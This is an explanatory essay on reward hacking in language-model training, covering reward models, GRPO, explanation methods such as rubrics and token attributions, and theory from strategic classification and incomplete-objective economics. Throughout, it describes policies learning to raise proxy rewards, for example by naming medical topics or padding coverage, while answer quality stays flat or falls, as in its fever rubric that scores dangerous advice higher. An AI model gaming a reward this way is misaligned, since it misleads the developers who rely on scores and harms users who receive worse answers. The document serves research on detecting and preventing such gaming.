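# Reward hacking against explained features: when raising a reward model's visible attributions does not improve quality

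## What a reward model is and what an explanation of one shows

A reward model is a neural network that gives a response to a prompt a single numerical score. Developers use these scores to train a language model, adjusting it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score comes without reasons, so researchers have built tools that explain it, for instance by tracing it to a citation or the mention of a side effect in the answer. Training the language model to produce more of the features in such an explanation sometimes improves its answers. In other cases, the features become more common but the answers get no better, or get worse, an outcome researchers call reward hacking.

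### Training against a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual procedure in three steps. Developers teach a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model against the reward model's scores. The language model in this last step is called the policy, meaning a rule for producing responses.

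The preferences come in pairs. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The reward model is normally itself a language model with a small extra layer, which turns its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number. Training adjusts the model so that the chosen response outscores the rejected one. The standard loss bears the names of the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

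$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference in scores into a probability that a person would prefer $y_c$. Equal scores give 50 per cent and a loss of 0.69, while a two-point lead for $y_c$ gives 88 per cent and a loss of 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference, so a score of 3.1 means nothing on its own. The loss has no term for why the person preferred $y_c$. The model can lower it by rewarding any property that distinguishes chosen from rejected responses in the data, whether that is accuracy or a confident tone.

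Many recent experiments update the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy generates a group of responses to one prompt, 64 in that paper, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm calculates each response's "advantage" by subtracting the group's mean from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, with a limit on how much any one step can change. In the basic version, every token in a response shares the same advantage, so the update reinforces useful sentences and padding equally when they appear in the same response with a positive advantage.

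Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the two models assign different probabilities to the same responses. The policy then maximises its average score minus $\beta$ times the divergence. Lambert derives the ideal solution to this trade-off:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

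where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. With $\beta = 0.5$, one extra point of score multiplies a response's odds against a rival by $e^2$, about 7.4. A larger $\beta$ weakens the effect without changing its direction: whatever lifts the score, the policy produces more of.

### When the score and the answer come apart

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective from the proxy reward. The true objective, or "quality" for short, is what developers want from a response, and nobody can observe it directly. The proxy reward is the score that training maximises instead. Problems start when the proxy reward ranks two responses in the opposite order from quality.

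Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. A baby that young with a fever should see a doctor at once. One answer is long. It lists possible causes and warning signs, such as a rash or unusual sleepiness, and advises seeing a doctor if the fever lasts more than two days. The other answer is a single line telling the parent to take the baby to a doctor now. A judge, meaning a language model that grades responses, then scores both answers against a rubric, a list of weighted written criteria.

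| Criterion | Weight | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names possible causes | 8 | met | not met |
| Lists warning signs | 10 | met | not met |
| Addresses when to see a doctor | 8 | met | met |
| Advises seeing a doctor at once | 10 | not met | met |
| Reward | | 26/36 = 0.72 | 18/36 = 0.50 |

The long answer scores higher, and eight of its points come from mentioning the topic on which its advice is dangerous. If both answers are in the same GRPO group, the update favours the long one. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in this way while quality stays flat or falls. Wang and colleagues use a narrower definition that requires quality to fall. The wider definition also covers training that raises the reward without changing quality.

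*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a test of real rubrics from medical training data. Before any training, the experimenters made small edits to a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded the change in reward, in points out of 100. Naming only the topic earned nothing (−0.4), so the judge did better there than in the invented case. But naming a concrete item, without any analysis, earned 7.3 points. Deleting the answer's key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, which is no more than it moved when the experimenters paraphrased the text. An answer could therefore score higher after losing its key recommendation if it also gained a medical term.

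### Five kinds of explanation

An explanation of a score attributes the reward to features of the response. These "explained features" can be single words, broad attributes, patterns inside the network or written criteria, and what a reader can learn about the long fever answer depends on which kind the explanation uses.

Token attributions give each token a number for its contribution to the score. The simplest method removes a word, scores the response again and takes the drop as that word's contribution. LIME and SHAP, two standard tools, perturb the input and estimate importance from the changes in the output, according to *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (2026). On the fever answer, "rash", "sleepiness" and "doctor" might get high numbers. These would show the reader which words contribute most to the score, but not whether the sentence around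 "doctor" is right. Separate numbers also represent combinations of words badly, and the danger in this answer comes from combining "doctor" with "two days". *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) is more precise, using a trained model to mark the tokens relevant to one given criterion. For "addresses when to see a doctor", it would presumably highlight the sentence with the bad advice as evidence that the answer met the criterion.

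Some reward models learn from human ratings to predict a separate score for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity, then combine the scores in a weighted sum. The fever answer might score high on helpfulness and middling on verbosity. This breakdown shows which broad property contributed most to the total, but Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) object in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* that each dimension remains opaque. A high helpfulness score doesn't show whether the warning signs or the two-day wait contributed to it.

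Their own proposal looks inside the network. While a reward model processes a response, its middle layers hold the text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and single numbers in that list rarely correspond to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a much longer set of features. Only a few may be active at a time, and the network trains until it can rebuild the original list from those few. The restriction tends to produce features that respond to one recognisable kind of content. Zhang and colleagues used 16 times as many features as activations and let the number of active ones reach 3/64 of the activations. For a layer with 4,096 activations, that makes 65,536 features with at most 192 active. The reward is then a plain sum,

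$$r = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its learned weight. To name the features, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, describe the passages that activated each one. One feature with a positive weight got the label "Calculations and programming", another "Ethical considerations".

For the fever answer, the display might show a feature called "medical warning signs" with a large contribution. The arithmetic is exact, because this reward model computes its score that way. The feature names are less reliable, because each is another model's summary of some examples. GPT-4o's description of the calculation feature covers technical and analytical contexts but not correctness, so a wrong calculation that looks tidy could well activate it too.

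A probe works in the opposite direction, starting from a concept the researcher has chosen. The researcher collects responses with and without the concept and trains a small classifier on the reward model's activations to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds, the activations carry information about the concept, but the score may not depend on that information. For example, a probe might detect "urges immediate care" almost perfectly in a reward model whose score is unaffected by it.

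Written rationales are the easiest form of explanation to read. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a prompt instructing the judge to give a brief explanation and then a number. For reward models that produce only a number, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a separate model to write the reasons, using pairs of higher- and lower-scoring responses. A rationale for the fever answer might praise it as thorough and clear about when to seek help, but it would omit the two-day wait unless the judge noticed it. Neither procedure ensures that the number follows from the rationale, and a plausible sentence can describe a feature that had no effect on the score.

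A rubric-based explanation gives a verdict and a weight for each criterion, as in the table above. It omits anything that no criterion covers, and usually the judge's reasons for each verdict. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* instructs the judge that grades single rubric items to evaluate only against the item it is given. A judge that follows this instruction while checking a response for warning signs has no reason to record bad advice elsewhere in the response.

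### Why so much of the evidence comes from rubrics

In rubric training the explanation is the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the usual formula:

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

The verdict $s_i$ is 1 if the judge marks criterion $i$ as met and 0 otherwise. Criteria for things to avoid have negative weights, and the clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. Real rubrics are much longer than the invented one. A rubric for a message about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. The criterion "lists concrete urgent warning signs" has a weight of 10, or about 4 per cent of the total.

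A rubric's verdicts and weights account for the whole reward. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also favours rubrics because the sum keeps its criterion-level structure, which lets researchers analyse errors one criterion at a time. When training increases the use of words that a token map highlights and quality falls, the map may have been wrong about what raised the score. A rubric removes most of that doubt because the experimenter knows which features earned reward and how much, and can check what happened to everything else. The judge can still get individual verdicts wrong. Much of the direct evidence on training against explained features therefore comes from rubrics, and it applies to other forms of explanation only with some caution.

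### Inspecting, maximising, disclosing

People can use an explanation simply to inspect a reward. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, recommend doing this before deployment to find where a learned reward departs from what users want. Training a policy and watching it instead is expensive, and when the policy does badly, it is hard to tell whether the reward or the training is at fault. Someone who inspects the fever rubric could notice that bad advice earns eight points and rewrite the criterion. If nobody rewrites it, the policy trains on the same score as before and can still exploit the flaw.

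Training can also maximise the explanation directly. Rubric training always does this, and training on token scores can too. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) starts from a single reward for each step of a response. Every token in the step receives that reward as a baseline, plus an adjustment based on its measured influence. The influence scores contain errors, and the baseline limits their effect on the policy.

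Finally, developers can give the policy the explanation, for example by putting the rubric in its prompt. RuscaRL does this while the policy writes its training answers, whereas in ordinary rubric training only the judge receives the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared the two methods on medical questions and found that quality, as measured by a separate AI judge, fell by about the same amount under both.

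The training loop makes that result less surprising. A policy samples many answers, and some happen to contain the rewarded feature. Those answers score above their group's average, so the update makes them more common, without the policy needing a description of the feature.

The table for the fever answer explains the score correctly but is a poor guide to what the parent should do. Any explanation of a reward therefore needs two tests. The first is whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that changing the named feature changes the score. He and colleagues check this by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response, removing it from the higher-scoring one, and rerunning the same reward model. The second is whether the named features produce quality, which requires an evaluator other than the reward model, such as a physician or a stronger judge not used in training.

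## Theory: why a higher score on a visible feature need not mean higher quality

A reward model can learn to reward a property that accompanies good answers without making them good, and a policy trained on its scores then produces more of that property. People respond to measures in much the same way. Borrowers open extra credit accounts before they apply for a loan, and students change schools to improve their class rank. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) surveys the research on such behaviour. This research distinguishes changes that make someone a better candidate from changes that only make them look like one.

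### Gaming and improvement

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) imagine a software company that filters job applicants partly by their open-source contributions. When applicants find out, they contribute more. If contributing teaches people to program, the extra contributions raise their skill. But if skilled programmers simply tend to contribute more, the extra contributions raise only the score. The company's past data could look the same in both cases.

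Miller and colleagues call a response to a score "improvement" when it changes the outcome that people care about, and "gaming" when it changes only the prediction. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $f$ the scoring rule and $\Delta(x,f)$ the features that someone with features $x$ adopts in response. The improvement that the rule induces is

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y_{X:=\Delta(x,f)}\big] - \mathbb{E}[Y],$$

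the average outcome after people adapt minus the average before. The subscript marks an intervention: someone sets the features to new values, and the outcome responds or doesn't. A model fitted to past data estimates something else, namely the average outcome among people who already had those values. If $I(f)$ is positive, the rule induces improvement. The formal definition counts everything else as gaming, including responses that make the outcome worse.

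For a language model, the policy corresponds to the applicant, the reward to the prediction, and quality to the outcome. A policy is gaming the rubric if it learns to earn points the way the long fever answer did, by raising a topic and giving bad advice on it.

### An effort budget, worked through

Suppose an answer has two features, correctness $c$ and coverage $d$, where coverage is the number of relevant topics it mentions. A unit of correctness takes 3 units of effort, a unit of coverage takes 1, and each answer is limited to 12 units of effort in total. Quality depends only on correctness, with $Q = 2c$. In the training data, however, the writers always produced equal amounts of both, so $c = d$. A reward model that learns $R = c + d$ therefore matches quality exactly on every training answer.

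An answer with $c = d = 3$ uses up the budget and has $R = Q = 6$. Within the same budget, replacing one unit of correctness with three units of coverage raises the score $R$ by 2 and lowers quality $Q$ by 2.

| Correctness | Coverage | Score $R$ | Quality $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Maximising $R$ leads to the bottom row. The best answer within the budget is in the top row and has the lowest score of the five. A faithful attribution for the final answer correctly assigns all 12 points to coverage, because removing coverage would reduce the score to zero.

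If we swap the effort each feature requires, so that a point of correctness takes 1 unit and a point of coverage takes 3, the starting answer still uses 12 units and scores 6, and the attribution still gives each feature 3 points. But maximising $R$ now gives $c = 12$ and $d = 0$, with a score of 12 and a quality of 24. Training quadruples quality, although the reward, the training data and the initial explanation are unchanged. If a point of either feature took 1 unit, every way of dividing the 12 units between them would score 12, and quality could be anywhere from 0 to 24.

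So the result depends on each feature's causal role and on how much effort each takes relative to the other. With a weighted sum like $R$, all the effort goes to whichever feature earns the most score per unit of effort. Coverage never adds quality in this example, but it does harm only when it earns more score than the other feature for the same effort.

The weights also affect the result of training, and the data do not determine them. Because $c = d$ in every training answer, any pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits perfectly. One such pair gives $R = 1.6c + 0.4d$. If each feature takes the same effort to raise as before, raising correctness now adds 0.53 points of reward per unit of effort and raising coverage adds 0.4, so training ends at $c = 4$ with a quality of 8. For the starting answer, a faithful attribution would give correctness 4.8 points under this reward and 3 under the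 old one. Each attribution accurately describes its own reward model, and the training data provide no basis for choosing between the models.

### What effort means for a language model

For a policy, the budget has to represent limits other than fatigue. One is the maximum response length. Sampling is another, because GRPO can reinforce only what some sampled answer already contains. A policy may rarely sample a correct solution to a hard problem, but it can add another item to a list at almost any time. The KL penalty is a third limit, because it discourages responses that were unlikely under the starting model.

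In their survey, Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about how easy features are to produce. They call traits such as length or deferential phrasing "survivor features" because they still influence the score after a reward model has compressed many human preferences into one number. They hypothesize that training shifts probability towards these traits because producing them is easier than improving the underlying reasoning. The hypothesis doesn't provide a way to tell in advance how easy a particular feature is to produce.

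Other assumptions carry over less well. Most of the work Podimata surveys assumes that people know the full scoring rule and choose the best response to it, although in practice they seldom have full information. A policy normally has no copy of the reward's formula and learns in small steps, so it may never reach the extreme answer in the bottom row of the table. But every step from the starting answer toward that extreme raises the score and lowers quality.

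Costs can also interact, and then even a feature with no causal effect can be a useful target. Miller and colleagues give an example with three variables, in which $X$ causes the outcome $Y$ and $Y$ causes $Z$, with some noise at each step. The score depends only on $Z$. Changing $Z$ directly does nothing for the outcome. For a pair of changes $a$ to $X$ and $Z$, the cost is $\tfrac{1}{2}a^\top C a$, where the entry $C_{12}$ of the matrix records whether changing both together costs more or less than changing them separately. When the determinant of $C$ is 1, the induced improvement is exactly $-C_{12}$. With

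$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

people raise $Z$ by 2 and also raise $X$ by 1, and the outcome improves by 1. Change both entries of $-1$ to $+1$ and people still raise $Z$ by 2 but lower $X$ by 1, so the outcome gets worse by the same amount. A medical policy might be in the favourable case if it had to work out the diagnosis before it could list the right warning signs. Rewarding the list would then improve the diagnosis as well.

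### Good incentives require causal knowledge

A reward designer would like a procedure that takes past data and returns a score that induces improvement. Miller and colleagues prove that such a procedure would also have to discover causes. Suppose two variables are directly linked but nobody knows which causes the other. The designer can use the procedure to look for a score that would raise the second variable when people can freely change only the first. If such a score exists, the first variable causes the second. If not, the second causes the first. Running the procedure once for each link gives the direction of every link in the causal graph.

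Past data alone cannot generally settle those directions, so it cannot generally produce good incentives either. Experiments can supply the missing knowledge. The proof assumes that the costs are known and that people can always change a cause in some way that raises its effect on average. Miller and colleagues add that they are not claiming the problem is computationally hard.

The two answers in a preference pair usually differ in length, tone, content and accuracy at once. An experimenter could instead change one feature of an answer and ask people whether it got better. That would provide causal evidence, at least for answers similar to the ones tested.

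### Explaining a score for audit or for guidance

The same distinction affects what an explanation should contain. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) discusses "recourse", which is advice on how to reverse a model's unfavourable decision. In its example, an insurer predicts the risk of a car from whether its owner is the driver and whether it is a minivan. Defensive drivers tend to buy minivans, and the model uses that correlation. A faithful explanation would show a customer that a minivan lowers the predicted risk, but buying one would not make the customer a more careful driver.

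König and colleagues conclude that explanations serve two purposes with different requirements. An auditor who wants to check or contest a model needs an explanation that is as faithful to it as possible, including its use of features like the minivan. Someone who wants advice needs only the actions that change both the prediction and the actual outcome. An explanation of a reward model that is useful to an auditor can therefore be a bad training target for a policy. The same explanation can serve both purposes when a model predicts accurately from causes alone.

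The method for selecting good advice requires the full set of equations that generate the features and the outcome, and it assumes that the features predict the outcome perfectly. A weaker version, which only advises changing causes of the outcome, still requires the causal graph and a model whose predictions remain accurate when people change those causes. Nobody has a causal graph of what makes an answer to an arbitrary prompt good.

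Another option is to remove the gameable features from the model, but this can make it less accurate. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that admits visitors if a model predicts they don't have Covid. Symptoms are good evidence of infection, so the model should use them, but a visitor who takes cough drops changes the prediction and stays infected. They would keep the symptoms in the model and give visitors different advice, such as getting vaccinated. Coverage might be similar to symptoms in a reward model. It could help rank answers written without knowledge of the reward and still be a poor thing to maximise.

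Gaming also changes the data that the next model trains on. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) models a lender that repeatedly scores applicants, advises them and refits the score. Advice that ignores causes leads people to make large changes that don't help them repay loans, such as opening dummy credit card accounts. The score then becomes less accurate, and after retraining the old advice stops working. On semi-synthetic and real credit data, accounting for causal effects reduced the incentive to game the score. The analysis assumes a linear score, quadratic costs and a known causal graph. Its guarantee that repeated retraining converges holds only if people's responses to the score are weak enough.

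One round of retraining would fix the reward in the worked example if the trained policy's answer were graded correctly. Suppose someone grades that answer, with $c = 0$ and $d = 12$, and correctly gives it a quality of 0. The only weighted sum that fits both this answer and the original data is $R = 2c$, and maximising it at the original costs gives $c = 4$ and a quality of 8. The new answer helps because it has coverage without correctness, a combination missing from the original data. If the grader is impressed by the coverage and awards 12, however, the old reward still fits perfectly and retraining doesn't change it.

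### When the reward leaves something out

In the worked example, the reward went wrong because it counted coverage as well as correctness, when only correctness mattered. Economists have long studied the opposite defect, a measure that omits something valuable. The classic work is Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 analysis of jobs with several tasks. An employer cannot observe effort directly and rewards what it can measure, while the worker divides effort between tasks. Wang and Huang's *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) summarises the main result, which is that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure.

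*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing a reward function to drafting a contract, since both require turning an intention into terms that can guide behaviour. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also connects reward design with the economics of employers and agents. The comparison is limited because a worker has private costs and some existing reason to do or avoid each task, while a policy's tendencies come from earlier training. Further training can also make a task easier for the policy, as well as change how much of the task it does.

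Wang and Huang apply the economic model to AI directly. Quality has $N$ dimensions and the evaluation covers only $K$ of them. The agent has a fixed budget of effort, and extra effort on any one dimension brings diminishing returns. If $w_i$ is the true value of dimension $i$ and $r_i$ its weight in the reward, the agent behaves as if the weights were

$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if evaluated} \\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if not evaluated} \end{cases}$$

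where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation rather than the true objective drives behaviour. They prove that every unevaluated dimension gets no more effort than it would ideally get, and strictly less whenever both solutions put some effort into everything. Total quality is below the ideal.

The size of the loss varies widely. If two dimensions are equally valuable ($w_i = 1$), quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the budget is 12, the ideal split is 6 units each, for a total quality of 4.90. If the reward covers only one dimension, with $r = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the split becomes 9.6 to 2.4 and total quality falls to 4.65, a loss of 5 per cent. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the dimension the reward omits gets about 0.1 units and the loss is 23 per cent.

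These losses are measured against an ideal with the same budget, not against quality earlier in training. If training also made the policy more capable, it would in effect enlarge the budget. With 24 units and $\lambda = 0.5$, the split is just as uneven, but total quality reaches 6.57. Wang and Huang call any such shortfall reward hacking, but their theorem doesn't show that quality stays flat or falls as the reward rises.

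They also propose an index, $D_i = \tilde{w}_i/w_i$, to predict before deployment which dimensions a policy will overdo. According to their corollary, an evaluated dimension gets too little effort whenever the reward weights it below its true value. This is not true in general, because effort also depends on the other weights. If $r$ is lowered to 0.9 in the example with $\lambda = 0.5$, the evaluated dimension still gets 9.4 units, above the ideal 6. The index is more useful for comparing dimensions than for judging one alone.

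Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds a dimension of quality and that some fraction of tool pairs adds another, so the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If half of all pairs add a dimension and developers can evaluate three dimensions per tool, the share evaluated is 92 per cent with 10 tools, 52 per cent with 20 and 12 per cent with 100. Many of the unevaluated interactions could be unimportant, so a falling share does not by itself mean a growing loss.

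The problem arises when a judge gives some qualities too little influence on the score, which can happen whether it returns one number or many. Wang and Huang argue that even if a judge can read the whole response and take every dimension into account, a single score gives only one dimension of feedback, however complex the judge. This seems too strong, because if a single score equalled true quality, maximising it would give the ideal result.

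Wang and Huang say their model doesn't apply under some conditions, such as when an evaluation covers every dimension, which they think is possible in formal verification. They also acknowledge that the same effort can improve more than one dimension. Careful reasoning may improve both accuracy and coherence, so rewarding one helps the other, though some shortfall remains unless the overlap is complete. They leave experimental tests of the predictions to future work. They also suggest that sufficiently capable agents would start to degrade the evaluation itself, but this is a conjecture supported by only a partial analysis.

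### How bad an omission can get

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse a machine that optimises an incomplete objective indefinitely. The world has $L$ attributes, and the designer's utility rises with each of them, but the machine's objective includes only $J < L$. Because resources are limited, raising some attributes eventually requires lowering others. If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective.

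The loss can exceed any limit if two further conditions hold. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The objective includes two of them, and whichever two the designer picks, utility rises at first, levels off and then drops below its starting level.

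Language-model training differs from the theorem's setting. The KL penalty and early stopping keep the policy from optimising indefinitely, and even the recommendation example shows early gains. Attributes of a text need not always compete, since a clearer explanation can also be more accurate. The harm one answer can do is also usually bounded. The theorem is best read as a warning about long optimisation when the omitted qualities use the same resources as the rewarded ones.

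Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that incomplete objectives can help. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of resource. An objective made up of the most sensitive attributes raises true utility for small enough changes, provided the machine doesn't waste resources. In the worked example, correctness adds two-thirds of a unit of quality per unit of effort and coverage adds nothing, so a reward for correctness alone would be such an objective. As one attribute grows, its sensitivity may fall below that of an omitted one, and the designer then has to revise the objective. Holding every omitted attribute constant also works in theory, but it is hard to do for a large and partly unknown set of qualities while changing everything else.

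### Rewards that cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares how two rewards rank policies, without considering what a reward omits. A proxy is "hackable" if some policy $\pi'$ has a higher expected proxy reward than another policy $\pi$ but a lower expected true reward. If no such pair exists, increasing the expected proxy reward cannot lower the expected true reward.

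Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If all three rooms matter equally, a proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable because it never ranks two outcomes in the wrong order. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts all three rooms equally can also fail. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 and cleaning the kitchen scores 1, although the kitchen is worth more than the other two together. The fever rubric has the same fault, because its other three criteria together outweigh the advice to see a doctor at once, although that advice mattered more than all of them combined.

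A robot that either cleans a room or leaves it alone has only a few possible policies. Language models assign probabilities, which can vary continuously, and the result for such policies is much more restrictive. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of available policies allows small changes in every direction, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards scores all policies equally. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and for two different weighted sums there is nearly always a change that raises one and lowers the other. In the worked example, that change is one unit less correctness and three more of coverage. Considering only policies that already score well doesn't help, because small changes in every direction are still possible among them.

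For a finite set of policies, however, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't constant always exists, as long as the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. These counts record how often each policy takes each action in each situation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition to the theorem. If the counts do lie on one line, a second reward can only rank the policies in the same order, in reverse, or all equal. A developer choosing between five finished models has a finite set, so suitable proxies exist, but to recognise one, the developer would need to know how the true reward ranks the five.

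The theorems apply less well to language models, partly because they cover only finite environments and rewards that depend on just the current state and action. A network also has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so training cannot move its policy in every direction. Skalse and colleagues show that either result can occur for infinite sets of policies restricted in this way. Their definition is also strict, because one tiny reversal in how a proxy ranks two policies makes it hackable, even if training would never find the harmful policy. They note that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

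*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a much smaller set of two policies, the optimised one and a reference. The question is then whether moving from the reference to the optimised policy raised the proxy reward and lowered the true reward. An experiment can approximately answer this by grading both policies with a better judge, but it can't check every policy that training might have produced.

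### Would a complete list of causes be enough?

Bad lists of features may be only part of the problem. If a reward instead counted everything that matters, and only features that cause quality, raising the score should raise quality, as it does for $R = 2c$ in the worked example.

The weights also have to be right. Suppose coverage does help a little, so that $Q = 2c + 0.5d$. On data where $c = d$, the reward $R = 1.25c + 1.25d$ fits perfectly. Both features now cause quality, and the reward omits no other cause. If each feature takes the same effort as before, coverage adds 1.25 points to the score per unit of effort and correctness adds 0.42, so training again puts all the effort into coverage. The score doubles from 7.5 to 15 while quality drops from 7.5 to 6. Fixed weights also cannot represent diminishing returns, such as a tenth warning sign that adds less than the second, or combinations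 like "see a doctor" with "after two days".

A harder problem is that no reward can measure correctness directly. It depends on a judge's verdict, which is an effect of correctness, like $Z$ in Miller and colleagues' example. A policy can change the verdict by getting the facts right, but perhaps also by sounding confident. So when a judge has to measure a list of causes, the reward depends on effects of those causes, and the outcome again depends on whether satisfying the judge is easier than being correct.

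To verify a list of features, someone would have to change each feature while holding the others constant, then ask an independent evaluator whether the answer improved. This is difficult with text because changing one feature often changes another. Adding a correct warning sign, for example, also makes an answer longer. Testing combinations would take many more experiments, since the 32 criteria in the rubric for the car accident message form 496 pairs. These tests would cover only the listed features, so they could not show that the list is complete.

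Checking that the reward fits existing answers doesn't replace those experiments. In the worked example, the score matches quality on every original answer, so checking more of them wouldn't reveal the problem. Skalse and colleagues recommend validating a trained policy before deployment. Here, a single answer from the trained policy, with a score of 12 and a quality of 0, would be enough to expose the fault, provided the grader could tell correctness from coverage.

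## Token attributions used as the reward: theory and trials

A reward model scores a response only after the last token, by which point the policy may have made hundreds of separate choices. If an attribution shows how much each token contributed to the score, training can reward each token by that amount instead. Researchers have tried this mainly to speed up training, but it also trains the policy directly on an explanation. Under certain conditions, this method provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but small departures from those conditions can create new ways to earn reward.

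### Dividing a score among tokens

The Shapley value, from game theory, treats the pieces of a response as players who earned the score together. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* with the response "I like apples", using made-up scores for every version with some words masked.

| Words kept | Score | Words kept | Score |
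|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | I, like | 0.9 |
| I | 0.3 | I, apples | 1.3 |
| like | 0.5 | like, apples | 1.7 |
| apples | 1.2 | all three | 2.1 |

To find the share of "I", imagine restoring the words in each of the six possible orders and noting how much the score rises when "I" goes in. It rises by 0.3 in the two orders where "I" comes first and by 0.4 in the two where it comes last. When "I" is in the middle, the rise is 0.4 after "like" and 0.1 after "apples". The average is 0.32. For a response with $N$ pieces, where $v(S)$ is the score when only the pieces in $S$ remain, the formula is

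$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in $S$ come before piece $i$. "Like" gets 0.62 and "apples" gets 1.17. In every order, the rises take the score from 0 to 2.1, so the three averages also add up to 2.1, apart from rounding.

LIME masks random sets of words, scores the results and looks for word weights whose sums come close to those scores:

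$$\min_{\phi}\; \sum_z \pi(z)\Big(v(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i\Big)^2 + \Omega(\phi)$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present, $\pi$ sets how much each masked version counts, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the weights equal the Shapley values under one choice of $\pi$ with no penalty. Under other choices, the weights need not add up to the score. For example, if all eight versions of "I like apples" count equally, the weights are 0.30, 0.60 and 1.15, which add up to 2.05.

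Exact Shapley values for a response of $N$ pieces require scoring $2^N$ versions of it, which is impossible for a long text. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides longer responses into phrases or sentences and gives each piece its share of the reward at its last token. In a summarisation task, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with single tokens and 7 with phrases. *SCAR* also replaces Shapley values with Owen values, which arrange the pieces in nested groups and add or remove other groups as whole blocks. The number of versions to score then grows only with $N^2$. Koo and colleagues also use Owen values and describe them as identical to Shapley values. The two can differ, but both add up to the full score.

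An earlier method uses attention weights, which the reward model computes anyway. These weights record how strongly a network draws on each token when it updates its internal state at another. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) averages, across parallel attention heads, the weights that the reward model's last layer uses to compute the score $r$. The averages are rescaled so that the weights $\alpha_t$ of the response's tokens add up to 1, and token $t$ receives $\alpha_t r$. Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the score, and a bad phrase in a good answer is still rewarded.

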